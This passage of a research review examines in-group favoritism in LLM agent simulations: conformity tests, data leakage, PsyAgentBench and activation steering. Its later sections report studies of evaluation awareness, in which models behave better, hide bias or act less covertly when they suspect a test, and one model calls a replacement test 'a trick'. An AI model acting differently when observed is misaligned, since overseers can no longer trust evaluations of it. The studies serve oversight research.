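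Longer logs had larger effects. The models gpt-5.6-luna and gpt-5.6-terra reached their maximum bias after two rounds, while gpt-4.1 and o3 were still becoming more biased somewhere between ten and twenty rounds. The label effect, which Chen measured without a log, did not change.

However, a log also made agents more generous. With a log, agents on nearly every model kept between 0 and 2.8 points, far less than they kept without it. Greater generosity alone can raise favoritism. Suppose an agent always gives 80 percent of what it gives away to its own group. If it keeps 7 points, it splits the other 3 into 2.4 and 0.6, and favoritism is 1.8. If a log makes it keep only 1 point, it splits the other 9 into 7.2 and 1.8, and favoritism is 5.4. The history effect is then 3.6 points, although the agent is as partial as before. Comparing the in-group's share of the points given away would avoid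 this problem.

The size of the effect also depended on the prompt's wording. Chen tested the original prompt, a version in plain prose, a compressed version and one that said "team" instead of "group". In the costless task, the label effect varied by 3 to 5 points between wordings, and it reached the 10-point maximum on gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.6-terra when the prompt said "team". With a stake, the label effect stayed small under every wording, but the history effect was less stable. The prose version reduced it from 3.77 to −0.10 on gpt-4.1-mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 on gpt-4o. The history effect stayed above 2 points under every wording on nine stronger models, and Chen limits the strong claim about history to those nine.

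### Names and aliases

Agents with a log kept favoring their own group even when the prompt hid the recipients' groups. But the log still listed everyone's group next to their name, so an agent choosing between A5 and A8 could look up which one was in its own group. The result therefore doesn't show that the bias persists without labels.

Chen tested this by giving the two recipients new names and leaving the log unchanged. When groups were hidden, favoritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, and from 6.58 points to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5. When groups were shown, the new names made practically no difference on 11 of the 15 models and changed favoritism by at most 1.4 points on the other four. Agents can therefore identify their own group by a label or by a familiar name.

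Chen presents this as a correction to Lee, but wrongly describes Lee's paper as finding a bias that survives hidden labels. Hiding the labels nearly eliminated the bias in Lee's simulations. Lee used "invisible" to describe bias that a simple count of compliments and criticisms would miss.

The alias test can't rule out a group bias, because even a strongly biased agent can't favor its own group when nothing shows which recipient is a member.

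### Scripted histories

The best evidence for copying comes from logs that Chen wrote. Agents read ten rounds of invented history and then divided points with a stake and with the recipients' groups hidden. There were six scripts:

- Each group favors itself.
- The agent's own group favors the other group.
- Everyone splits the points evenly.
- Each group favors itself, but the log shows only everyone else's choices.
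- Each group favors itself, but the log shows only the agent's own past choices.
- Each group favors itself, but this in-group recipient has always been stingy to the agent (0 to 2 points) and this out-group recipient has always been generous (8 to 10).

The numbers below are points of favoritism, so a negative number means that the agent gave more to the out-group member.

| Model | Groups favor themselves | Own group favors the other | Even splits | Others' choices only | Own choices only | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
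|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | −5.04 | 1.15 | 4.21 | 5.07 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.42 | −6.44 | 0.76 | 5.84 | 5.36 | −1.62 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | −9.01 | 0.24 | 8.43 | 6.33 | −8.85 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | −6.72 | 0.02 | 4.96 | 0.23 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | −5.44 | 0.85 | 6.52 | 5.23 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | −5.91 | 0.03 | 3.63 | 1.61 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | −3.23 | 0.00 | 0.65 | −0.28 | −4.02 |

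For example, gpt-4.1 gave its own side 6.42 points more after reading that each group favored itself. After ten rounds of even splits, it gave its own side only 0.76 points more. When its own group had favored the other side, gpt-4.1 also favored the other side, by 6.44 points. It preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of its own group, though only by 1.62 points. When it saw only its own past choices, it still favored its own side by 5.36 points, and when it saw only everyone else's, it did so by 5.84.

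All fifteen OpenAI models and all three Claude models favored the out-group after watching their own group do so. Greater generosity can't explain this, because an agent that merely gave more away would not switch to favoring the out-group. Chen also cites the reversal in reply to critics who suspect that models are reciting a famous result.

The reversal is almost perfectly symmetrical. If agents had a fixed group bias as well as a habit of copying, the bias would raise favoritism after both kinds of history, and the average of the two scores would be above zero. For gpt-4.1, the average of 6.42 and −6.44 is −0.01. For every OpenAI model, the average is within 0.64 points of zero. This is strong evidence against a bias that adds a constant amount to favoritism, at least when agents have a record to follow.

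This result does not exclude a smaller bias, or one that depends on agents seeing a label when they choose, since Chen hid the labels in this test. Every OpenAI model also favored its own side slightly after ten rounds of even splits, when exact copying would have given a difference of zero. The difference was more than a point on five of the models and reached 1.56 on gpt-5.2.

### A model that waits for an example, and one that resists it

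In the live societies, gpt-6-astra looked impartial, splitting the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But the scripts show that this depended on what it had seen. After a biased history, it favored its own side by 5.61 points, and after watching its own group favor the other side, it favored the other side too.

Chen calls astra's fairness self-fulfilling. Every agent in a live astra society ran on the same model and opened with an even split, so each agent saw only even splits and kept making them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way. A society that mixed astra agents with more biased ones might develop differently.

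Claude Opus 5.5 copied its group only when the group had favored the out-group, giving the out-group 3.23 points more. When each group had favored itself, the model gave its own group just 0.83 points more. It also gave 4.02 points more to an outsider who had been generous. Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance to favor its own group.

Conformity alone doesn't easily explain that reluctance. Opus was shown equally clear examples in both cases but followed one set much more than the other, so it must already have had a preference. That preference may come from training in fairness or generosity. It looks more like a disposition than anything else in the scripted tests, and it goes against in-group bias.

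### Copying, repaying or continuing a pattern

Reciprocity, as well as conformity, could explain the scripted results, because a log also shows how others have treated the agent. If each group favors itself, the agent's teammates have been generous to it and the outsiders have not. If its own group favors the other side, its teammates have been stingy to it. An agent that reciprocates would favor its own group after the first history, turn against it after the second, and treat both sides alike after ten rounds of even splits, which is also what conformity predicts.

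The script with the stingy insider separates the two explanations, because the group's example favors the insider while the agent's own experience favors the outsider. The eleven stronger OpenAI models followed their own experience, by 1.3 points on gpt-4o and almost 9 on gpt-5.6-terra, while the four smallest followed the group. Chen describes this as individual reputation overriding a norm where the model can keep track of reputation. But this means that on the stronger models, copying the group is the weaker influence whenever an agent has personal experience of both recipients. Even gpt-6-astra, which Chen calls "a pure conformist", went against its group's example by 7.51 points to favor an outsider who had been generous to it.

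Visible labels weakened this effect in mid-sized models. When Chen showed the groups as well as the names, gpt-4.1 went from preferring the generous outsider by 1.62 points to preferring the stingy insider by 0.5 points.

An expectation of cooperation might explain why agents favor newcomers from their own group, which direct repayment can't. Imagawa et al. (2026) studied this in people, with real money. They told all 287 participants in their final sample that they belonged to the Klee group, and had them choose between two options. Option A paid 200 yen if the partner also chose A, and nothing otherwise. Option B always paid 100 yen. Option A therefore pays more on average if the partner is more likely than not to choose it.

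| Partner | Chose A | Expected the partner to choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Klee member | 78% | 81% |
| Group unknown | 71% | 71% |
| Kandinsky member | 66% | 67% |

In Imagawa et al.'s study, people who expected more cooperation from their own group than from the other were far more likely to favor it. How much they cared about each group's payoff did not predict their choices. The study asked about expectations only after each choice, so some people may have adjusted their prediction to fit what they had just done. Still, the results suggest that favoritism can depend on what people expect from their group. In Chen's societies, the log could give agents the same expectation. A newcomer in a one-off decision can't return the favor, but an agent that has just read ten rounds of exchanges may not account for this.

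When agents saw only their own past choices, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models showed between 4.5 and 8.2 points of favoritism. Neither conformity nor repayment explains this, because the agents had no information about how the rest of their group behaved or how anyone had treated them. They were being consistent with themselves, or just continuing a pattern.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a tendency of this kind: the more closely a new task resembles a stored record, the more closely an agent's output resembles the stored output. The effect should be strong in Chen's tests, where the log and the decision both involve dividing ten points between a member of each group. The log may then work more like a set of worked examples than a memory of how a group behaves. But this explanation can't be true of every model, since gpt-6-astra followed the others' choices and practically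 ignored its own.

The log may also be a demand characteristic, since an agent that wants to give the expected answer can find it there, repeated for ten rounds. This would produce favoritism, even splits or a reversal in the same cases where Chen found them. The live societies are less open to this objection, because no researcher decided what their logs would contain. Opus's behavior also counts against the objection, since an agent looking for the expected answer should have found it as easily in one script as in the other. A more direct test would show agents a biased log and tell them that the researchers expect equal treatment, as in the bounding method of de Quidt and colleagues.

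### Why agents follow their own group

Suppose a Blue agent reads a log in which Blue agents favor Blue and Gold agents favor Gold. If it copied everyone equally, the two patterns would cancel out. To become biased toward Blue, it has to give more weight to what Blue agents did, or infer the rule that agents favor their own group and apply it to itself. Both routes depend on the agent's own group membership. So conformity doesn't fully replace group bias as an explanation, because it leaves open why an agent treats one group as the example to follow.

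Soffer and colleagues found that a wrong answer influenced models more when it came from members of their own group. They also tested what happens when one agent disagrees with the others and gives the correct answer. In Asch's experiments with people, one such dissenter cut conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent.

In the models, the effect of an ally who gave the right answer depended on the ally's group. Averaged over three ways of forming groups, models followed a wrong in-group majority in 16.7 percent of trials without an ally, 16.4 percent with an ally from their own group, and 21.4 percent with an ally from the other group. The increase with an ally from the other group is hard to explain unless conformity itself contains a group bias.

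Agents in Chen's study also seem to learn a rule about groups rather than a list of whom to favor. In another experiment, agents went through scripted futures in which they had moved to a different group. Agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models then favored strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one.

Chen says the agents follow a norm, but a norm usually involves more than a common pattern of behavior. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes researchers who treat convergence among agents as proof of a norm. It distinguishes expectations about what others do from expectations about what others think one should do. Most of Chen's scripts vary only what others do.

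*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) makes a related objection to conformity tests in which the other "participants" are only lines of text. These participants can't respond to the model or affect anything at stake for it, whereas people often conform because others can accept or reject them. Chen's scripted histories have the same limitation. The live societies are closer to a real social setting, because agents can give less to those who have treated them badly.

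Some evidence suggests that models also respond to social pressure. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that four of six models tended to conform more when they had to vote in public. Public voting should make no difference to a model that uses others' answers only as information about the truth. But making the vote public also changes the prompt, and a model may have learned that people in stories give way when others are watching.

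Chen's later experiments on betrayal come closest to testing approval. In five scripted rounds, two members of the agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. On 12 of 15 models, agents then gave much less to other members of their group, including some who had not been involved. They mostly kept the points instead of giving them to the other group.

Chen then tried three remedies: the offenders apologized, they returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. All three helped on most models, and on 14 of 15 models the reprimand restored the agents' stated attachment to their group the most. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal, favoritism on gpt-5.6-terra was 2.3 points with no remedy, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand.

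Chen expected this result from agents that follow their group's norms, since a reprimand shows what the group approves of. The result would also fit agents that expect better treatment from a group that has defended them. A separate test provides clearer evidence that agents follow their group's judgment. After a member of their group cheated, nearly all agents on most models gave up a point to disavow the cheater. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share that did so fell to 44 percent on gpt-4.1, 42 percent on gpt-4o and 8 percent on o3.

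One of Chen's predictions failed. If agents copy what they see their group do, seeing a member share a prize they won with the group should make them more generous to the whole group. On all but the two smallest models, the points agents gave to other members changed by no more than 0.15. Chen suggests that a single act affects one agent's reputation, while establishing a norm takes repeated behavior. This fits the finding that longer logs have larger effects, but Chen proposed it only after seeing the result.

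## Whether the effect depends on recognizing a famous experiment

An agent that copies its group is following a record in the prompt, but it could also be following the published 1971 result, which it may know even if no prompt mentions it. Data leakage means that an experiment and its known result appear in a model's training text. A model that recognizes the minimal-group task and answers as the Bristol boys did will look biased whether or not it tends to favor its own side.

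Researchers have argued about this most directly over a different experiment, the naming game.

### The dispute over the naming game

In the naming game, two players each pick a name from a list without conferring. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested this game on populations of 24 agents, with ten letters as the names. A program paired the agents at random, and each agent remembered only its last five games. The prompt described a two-player game and did not mention a larger population. The populations still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Ashery and colleagues concluded that the agents had developed a social convention spontaneously, as groups of people do in the laboratory.

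Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. First, when two agents matched, the program running the game cut each agent's list down to the matching letter, which made repetition more likely whatever the model did. Second, models have read about coordination games, so the agents may have been reproducing known findings.

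To find out whether models knew the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 of them the description from the original prompt. They asked whether it resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Each model answered ten times. Most recognized a coordination game and knew that a successful player should repeat its choice. They were worse at predicting how the game would converge, though many did so correctly.

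Barrie and Törnberg call an agent that works out a convention and one that remembers how such games go "observationally equivalent" because both would make the same choices. They doubt that disguising the game with strange symbols would help, because a model could still recognize its structure. They think researchers would need either a completely new game or strict control over the training text to tell the two apart. They add that experiments with people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

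*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argues that knowing the game would not have produced the original results. When the researchers asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, every answer was one opponent. The best strategy against one opponent is to keep repeating the first letter that works. If everyone in a population did that, different pairs would get stuck on different letters and the population would never agree. The populations did agree, so the agents must have adapted to the partners they met.

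The reply also cites results other than agreement. Some letters won more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no preference. A small minority of agents that always played a new letter could overturn an established convention. Populations running on Llama 3.1 sometimes switched letters without such a minority. An agent applying the textbook strategy would have stayed with the winning letter.

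The reply is convincing about the populations, because a model could not have learned from the literature which letter should win. It is weaker on the individual agents, whose habit of repeating what worked may well come from texts on game theory. The reply accepts this possibility but says it would not be a problem. Barrie and Törnberg show that the models had relevant knowledge, but not that the agents used it.

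The minimal-group experiment is more exposed to this objection than the naming game. A model can infer from Tajfel's experiment which recipient should get more, but it can't infer which letter to choose just from knowing about conventions. A footnote in the reply concedes the point for a similar case, the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. In informal trials in early 2024, most models said when asked that they had based their choices on the existing literature. Chen's agents can't have been repeating the 1971 result when they favored the other group after watching their own group do so, but a single allocation between two labeled strangers doesn't rule out that explanation.

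### What a model can name when asked

*The PIMMUR Principles* asked models a similar question about a wider range of studies. A January 2026 version of the audit gave five models the agents' instructions from 34 papers and asked them to infer what each simulation was about. They were right in 47.6 percent of cases overall, ranging from 38 percent for Llama 4 Scout to 52.9 percent for GPT-4o and Qwen3. The models were often better than human annotators at recognizing classic experiments.

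Recognition varied widely between studies. All five models identified a study of conformity and the study of balance theory, but several of the others were not identified by any model. None of the 34 papers was about minimal groups. A prompt that mentions Klee, Kandinsky and a matrix of points would probably be easy to recognize, while one about a Blue team and a Gold team might be harder.

A model that can name a study when asked doesn't necessarily use that knowledge when it takes part in one. Asking a model whether a setup resembles a known theory prompts it to look for a match, while asking it to divide ten points gives it no particular reason to. Flint Ashery and colleagues also point out that the prompt may override the model's prior knowledge, although they admit this is hard to test.

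Woodley and colleagues found that telling people which result the researchers expected had little effect, so knowledge may matter little even when a subject has it in mind.

Agents give stronger evidence of recognition when they mention a theory without being asked. In the auditors' rerun of the balance-theory study, agents that could see who liked whom often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning to justify their choices, so they had evidently recognized the experiment. But the version that concealed the theory also concealed the friendships, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of recognition. Isolating it requires keeping the task the same and changing only the information the model has about the study.

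### Telling the model which experiment it is in

Bose built a set of tests called PsyAgentBench to make this comparison. Each experiment has a textbook version and a version with the same structure but invented content. For each version, one prompt names the experiment, for example by telling the agent that it is taking part in a replication of Asch's conformity experiment, and another presents the task as routine work. Agents had either no persona, a "warm, cooperative" one that valued group harmony, or a skeptical one that was comfortable with disagreeing. Bose ran each of the twelve combinations 20 times, with 8 to 12 items per run, and released 41,904 trials.

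In the conformity test, five scripted agents gave the same wrong answer before the model answered. The model had to answer a question about the length of lines in the textbook version and match strings of symbols in the invented version. The table shows how often models without a persona followed the wrong majority.

| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
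| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 39.2% |

Naming the experiment had no real effect on the two Llama models, but it greatly changed the responses of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When that model conformed, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it, so it had not misjudged the lines. In one case, it wrote that it was following the group's consensus although the correct line was 15 units long.

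gpt-oss-120B seems to have performed a famous experiment on request, but recognizing the experiment may not explain why it conformed. The unnamed version still had the lines, the other participants and their unanimous mistake. If the model knew the experiment well enough to act it out, it would probably have recognized those features, yet it never conformed in that version. Either it didn't recognize the experiment without the name, or recognizing it wasn't enough to make it conform. The name may also have worked as an instruction, since telling a model that it is in a conformity experiment comes close to telling it to conform. Bose also considers this explanation and cannot rule it out.

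When the prompt named the experiment and described the agent as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B followed the majority in 46.2 percent of trials with lines but only 3.8 percent in the invented version with symbols. A model that remembers one particular experiment would behave like this. With the same persona, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7 percent of trials with lines and 85.8 percent with symbols, so it was applying something more general than a memory of that experiment. The comparison between the models is imperfect because the Llama models sometimes got the symbols wrong even without a majority to mislead them.

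The open models that Soffer and colleagues tested sometimes followed a wrong majority even when the prompt didn't name Asch, on a task other than comparing line lengths. The conformity result may differ because comparing line lengths is too easy for a model to have any doubts.

### When naming a bias does nothing

Bose ran three more experiments, on gpt-oss-120B alone, that did not involve allocation between groups. The first tested framing, the tendency to prefer a sure outcome when the options are presented as gains and to gamble when they are presented as losses. This effect also depended on whether the prompt named the experiment. On a scale where people score about 0.5, the model without a persona scored 0.02 on the textbook problem without the name and 0.62 with it. With invented content, naming the experiment raised the score from 0.02 to 0.79.

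A model repeating a textbook statistic should have shown the larger effect on the textbook problem. The model may instead have learned how framing experiments generally turn out and applied that to new material. But Bose used only one scenario for each version, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 could be due to the particular scenarios.

In the other two experiments, the name hardly mattered. One tested anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward an irrelevant number. The model ignored the number on factual questions it could answer, but adopted it almost completely when asked about an invented quantity. In that case the number was the only information available, so using it may have been reasonable. The other experiment tested the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with a failing project because of money already spent. The model showed practically no such tendency under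 any condition.

The prompt named the sunk cost experiment, and any model familiar with the literature could predict the expected result. If gpt-oss-120B gave the expected answer whenever it recognized what a study was about, it should have done so here, but it didn't. The task did state that abandoning the project was the better choice, which may have outweighed the hint. Still, the result shows that recognizing the hypothesis isn't always enough to produce the behavior, even in a model that readily gives the expected answer in other experiments.

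### Refusals in the minimal-group test

Bose's minimal-group test also had two versions, one with the Klee and Kandinsky groups and one with nonsense-named groups assigned by coin flip. The only model tested was again gpt-oss-120B, and it often refused to divide the points. The table gives the share of refusals.

| Groups | Study named in the prompt | No persona | Agreeable persona | Skeptical persona |
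|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | No | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Klee and Kandinsky | Yes | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Nonsense names | No | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Nonsense names | Yes | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Bose nearly missed this because the program that read the answers searched for refusals with a straight apostrophe. The model wrote curly ones, so the program first counted the refusals as formatting errors.

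Naming the study raised the refusal rate by 9.4 percentage points for the painters' groups and lowered it by the same amount for the nonsense groups. Each change is only a little more than chance could produce with 160 trials per condition. Bose suggests that the name led the model to treat the nonsense version as a harmless exercise and not as real discrimination. The personas had a much clearer effect, since either one made the model divide the points far more often. Refusals may therefore be less of a problem in simulations like Lee's, where every agent has a personality.

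Bose measured favoritism as a share of the points available. When the prompt named the study, the score was 0.215 to 0.248 for the painters' groups and 0.134 to 0.146 for the nonsense groups, with either no persona or the agreeable one. The skeptical persona reduced the score to about 0.08. With ten points to divide, a score of 0.248 means the in-group member got about 6.2 points and the out-group member 3.8. Bose's benchmark for people is 0.35.

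The smaller effect for the nonsense groups could mean that the model relied partly on its memory of Tajfel's experiment. But two people who prefer Klee also have something in common, unlike two people on the same side of a coin flip, and that could make a model treat them differently.

Bose compares conformity between prompts that name the study and prompts that don't, but reports minimal-group favoritism only for prompts that name it. The report therefore doesn't show whether favoritism depends on naming the study, although anyone could calculate the missing figures from the released trials.

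Even then, unequal refusals would make the results hard to interpret. Suppose a model would split ten points 8 to 2 in 40 out of 100 trials and evenly in the other 60, so average favoritism is 2.4 points. Now the researcher names the study, and the model refuses 24 times but would otherwise have answered as before. If all the refusals come from the biased trials, 16 biased answers remain among 76, and average favoritism falls to 1.3. If they all come from the even splits, it rises to 3.2. A researcher who looked only at the remaining answers would conclude that naming the study had roughly halved the bias or increased it by about a third, when it had only made the model refuse more often. Since nobody knows how the model would have answered the refused trials, the researcher can't tell from the data which way the error goes.

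### When recognition hides a bias

A refusal is visible in the data. But if a model divides the points evenly because it suspects the task is testing it for bias, its answer looks the same as an unbiased model's.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model can have it without knowing which experiment it is in. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) treats recalling a known test from the training text as one route to it, and inferring the test from context as another. A model that has never read about Tajfel could still see two team names and ten points and conclude that someone is checking whether it is fair.

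Recognizing the experiment can bias the results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has realized that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In a minimal-group task, the first would hide favoritism and the second might encourage it, since playing the loyal team member does no harm when the points are worthless.

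In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that models' believing they are being tested can suppress a bias. They asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Another version reversed the rule. Most models shifted their estimates toward whichever side benefited the good cause.

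The researchers then added an opening sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior". This greatly reduced the bias in most models they tested. The bias almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed slightly in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Betley and colleagues take this as evidence that the original bias was not due to hidden awareness of a test, since otherwise the added sentence should have made no difference.

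Their result also means a model that becomes suspicious on its own may look less biased than it normally is. The sentence could have acted as a request to be careful, so unprompted suspicion might have a weaker effect. But in the models that often mentioned a test unprompted, the answers that mentioned one were also somewhat less biased.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about a test of whether models resist being replaced. One model wondered in its reasoning whether the test was "a trick" and chose what it called the safe answer. If models hold back when they notice a test, the study underestimates the bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found lower bias scores when models reasoned before answering, but cautions that reasoning may only have made them better at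 that particular task.

### How much awareness matters

Researchers disagree about how much evaluation awareness changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often the model acted covertly. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who report that a model's skill at spotting tests does not predict whether it will behave differently in one.

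A model can register the difference between a test and an ordinary prompt without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of prompt using the internal activity of each of six models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

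Given these findings, the models that looked fair in Chen's experiments, such as gpt-6-astra and the newest Claude models, may have no group bias, or they may have recognized a test for one. Chen attributes gpt-6-astra's even splits to conformity, since a biased log was enough to make it partial.

That is some evidence against the idea that the model was hiding a bias from the researcher. A log full of team names and lopsided splits should make a bias test easier to recognize, and so make the model more careful. However, the log may also have made favoritism look acceptable, which would remove the reason to hide it. Researchers could check for hidden bias by giving the models the same costless allocation with and without a sentence saying that it is a test, as Betley and colleagues did. If that sentence made an otherwise partial model fair, the even splits of the newest models would be weaker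 evidence that those models are impartial.

### A prompt that names the wrong experiment

When Bose names the experiment in a prompt, the prompt reveals both that the model is in a psychology experiment and which behavior the experiment is about. A prompt that names the wrong experiment would separate the effects of these two cues. Bose proposes this test but has not yet run it.

In the conformity task, the prompt could describe the line comparison as a study of anchoring. If gpt-oss-120B still followed the wrong majority, being told it was in an experiment would have been enough for it to recognize Asch's setup and act accordingly. If it went back to giving the right answer, the 83.3 percent would look like a response to the word "conformity". The model might even treat the other agents' answers as anchors, which would be strong evidence that it was responding to whichever effect the prompt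 named.

A researcher could give a model the same allocation choice between a Klee member and a Kandinsky member, describing it as a routine task, a minimal-group study, an anchoring study or a study of fairness. Favoritism that appeared only under the minimal-group description would be a response to the name. If it appeared under both the minimal-group and anchoring descriptions but not in the routine task, the model would be reacting to being told it was in an experiment. A drop under the fairness description alone would suggest that the model was trying to produce the result each study appeared designed to find.

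If favoritism stayed the same under all four descriptions, the name would not be the cause, but the model might still have recognized Tajfel's task from the painters and the points. To check this, the researcher would have to repeat the test with unfamiliar groups and a different kind of decision. The researcher would also have to count the refusals under each description, because changing the name can affect how often the model refuses.

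## Evidence from inside the models and from biases learned by experience

Even carefully varied prompts give researchers only the model's answers as evidence, so some have measured and altered the activity inside a model while it deals with another group. Others have looked for group bias in agents that have no team to be loyal to or have never processed any text.

### Threat and hostility inside a model

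In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) asked whether conflict comes more from realistic threats (to safety and resources) or symbolic threats (to values and traditions). They built a virtual town of 25 agents running on Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. They split the agents at random into Group A and Group B and let them plan, move around and talk for three simulated days.

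The researchers had a program repeatedly add statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" to what the agents perceived and remembered. In the control condition, it added statements denying any such feeling. Realistic threat raised the rate of hostile acts toward the other group about twice as much as symbolic threat did, and symbolic threat added almost nothing when realistic threat was already present.

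The behavior in the town is weak evidence of a disposition, because a prompt that tells an agent it feels threatened already gives it much of a hostile role. The choice of model also mattered. In early trials, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 refused to act with hostility or suppressed it completely, so Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral.

But they also looked inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which encode what the model has extracted from the text so far. To find a pattern for realistic threat, the researchers gave the model 120 short scenes in which another group threatened people's safety or resources, and 120 matched scenes in which it didn't. They then subtracted one average from the other:

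*v* = average activations in threatening scenes − average activations in harmless scenes

They found a pattern for symbolic threat in the same way. On 300 new scenes of each kind, threatening scenes matched the relevant pattern better than harmless ones did, by 2.9 standard deviations for realistic threat and 1.25 for symbolic threat. The two patterns were also clearly different.

They derived the hostility pattern from the model's own behavior. They described 20 everyday encounters with a member of the other group, such as a meeting in a café, and instructed the model to give hostile responses in some runs and calm ones in others. The pattern is the difference between the average activations in the hostile and calm runs.

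Steering means adding or subtracting such a pattern, *v*, in a model's activations while it writes. Each activation *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. If the model then behaves differently on the same prompt, the pattern has a causal effect on the behavior.

Abdurahman and colleagues steered the model in 20 new encounters that neither told it to be hostile nor mentioned a threat. GPT-4o rated the responses for hostility from 1 to 5. The average was 1.63 without steering, 4.44 with the hostility pattern added and 1.40 with it subtracted. Adding the hostility pattern had an effect of 5.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the pattern produced by planted statements of realistic threat and 0.78 for the one produced by statements of symbolic threat.

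### What steering proves

The experiment shows that the hostility pattern causes hostile responses. The prompt's wording was the same with and without steering, so no cue in it can explain the difference in responses.

This result doesn't show what the pattern represents. The researchers extracted the pattern from responses they had instructed the model to write, and a pattern for acting out hostility would have raised the ratings just as much as one for real hostility. The pattern also may not be specific to groups. Every test encounter involved a member of the other group, so a pattern for general aggression would have raised the ratings too.

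Subtracting the pattern could have been more informative, because it can show whether a model's existing bias depends on that pattern. But the unsteered responses were so mild that there was little hostility to remove.

Abdurahman and colleagues propose that the planted statements create a sense of threat, which activates hostility, which leads to hostile acts. Part of their data fits this poorly. Statements about symbolic threat moved the model further toward the hostility pattern than statements about realistic threat (6.4 standard deviations versus 3.9), yet realistic threat caused more hostility in the town. The strength of the pattern is therefore not a reliable guide to how agents will behave.

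A better test of group bias would start with unprompted favoritism. Researchers could extract a pattern of internal activity from the point-dividing task, subtract it while the same model schedules computing time for two colleagues, and see whether any favoritism disappears. They would also need to compare this pattern with those for playing a role and for recognizing that the model is being tested.

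*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that could help with this. A probe is a direction in the activations that researchers find from labeled examples of a trait. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into features people can interpret, without needing labels. Fan and colleagues used both to steer agents running on Llama 3.3 70B through four tasks, which included choosing between a safe payment and a gamble and listing uses for a brick. Both tools often worked better than describing a character in the prompt, but their advantage shrank when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

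Probes were better at shifting a trait chosen in advance, while autoencoders could reveal traits the researchers hadn't specified. None of the tasks involved groups. In a minimal-group experiment, an autoencoder could show whether two team names activate features related to loyalty, rivalry, fairness or psychology experiments. An active feature doesn't necessarily affect the model's choice, so researchers would still have to steer the feature and see whether the choice changes.

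### Training against "us" and "them"

Researchers can also intervene by retraining the model. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, collected 3,000 model-written sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" and paired them with biased and neutral moral judgments. They trained three models to produce the neutral judgments and to rank them above the biased ones. GPT-4.1 then scored new sentences for bias from 0 to 100.

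| Model | "We" score before | "We" score after | "They" score before | "They" score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.1 | 22.6 | 75.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-2 | 68.7 | 21.4 | 65.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 64.5 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 27.3 |

The paper's headline figure is a reduction of up to 69 percent, although LLaMA's "they" score fell by 76 percent. Putting up to three examples in the prompt, without training, reduced these scores by at most 22 percent. GPT-4.1 both helped write the training data and scored the results, which could exaggerate the method's effect. But on a separate measure, based on a dictionary of happy and unhappy words, the gap between "we" and "they" sentences also fell, from 0.47 to 0.05 on a nine-point scale.

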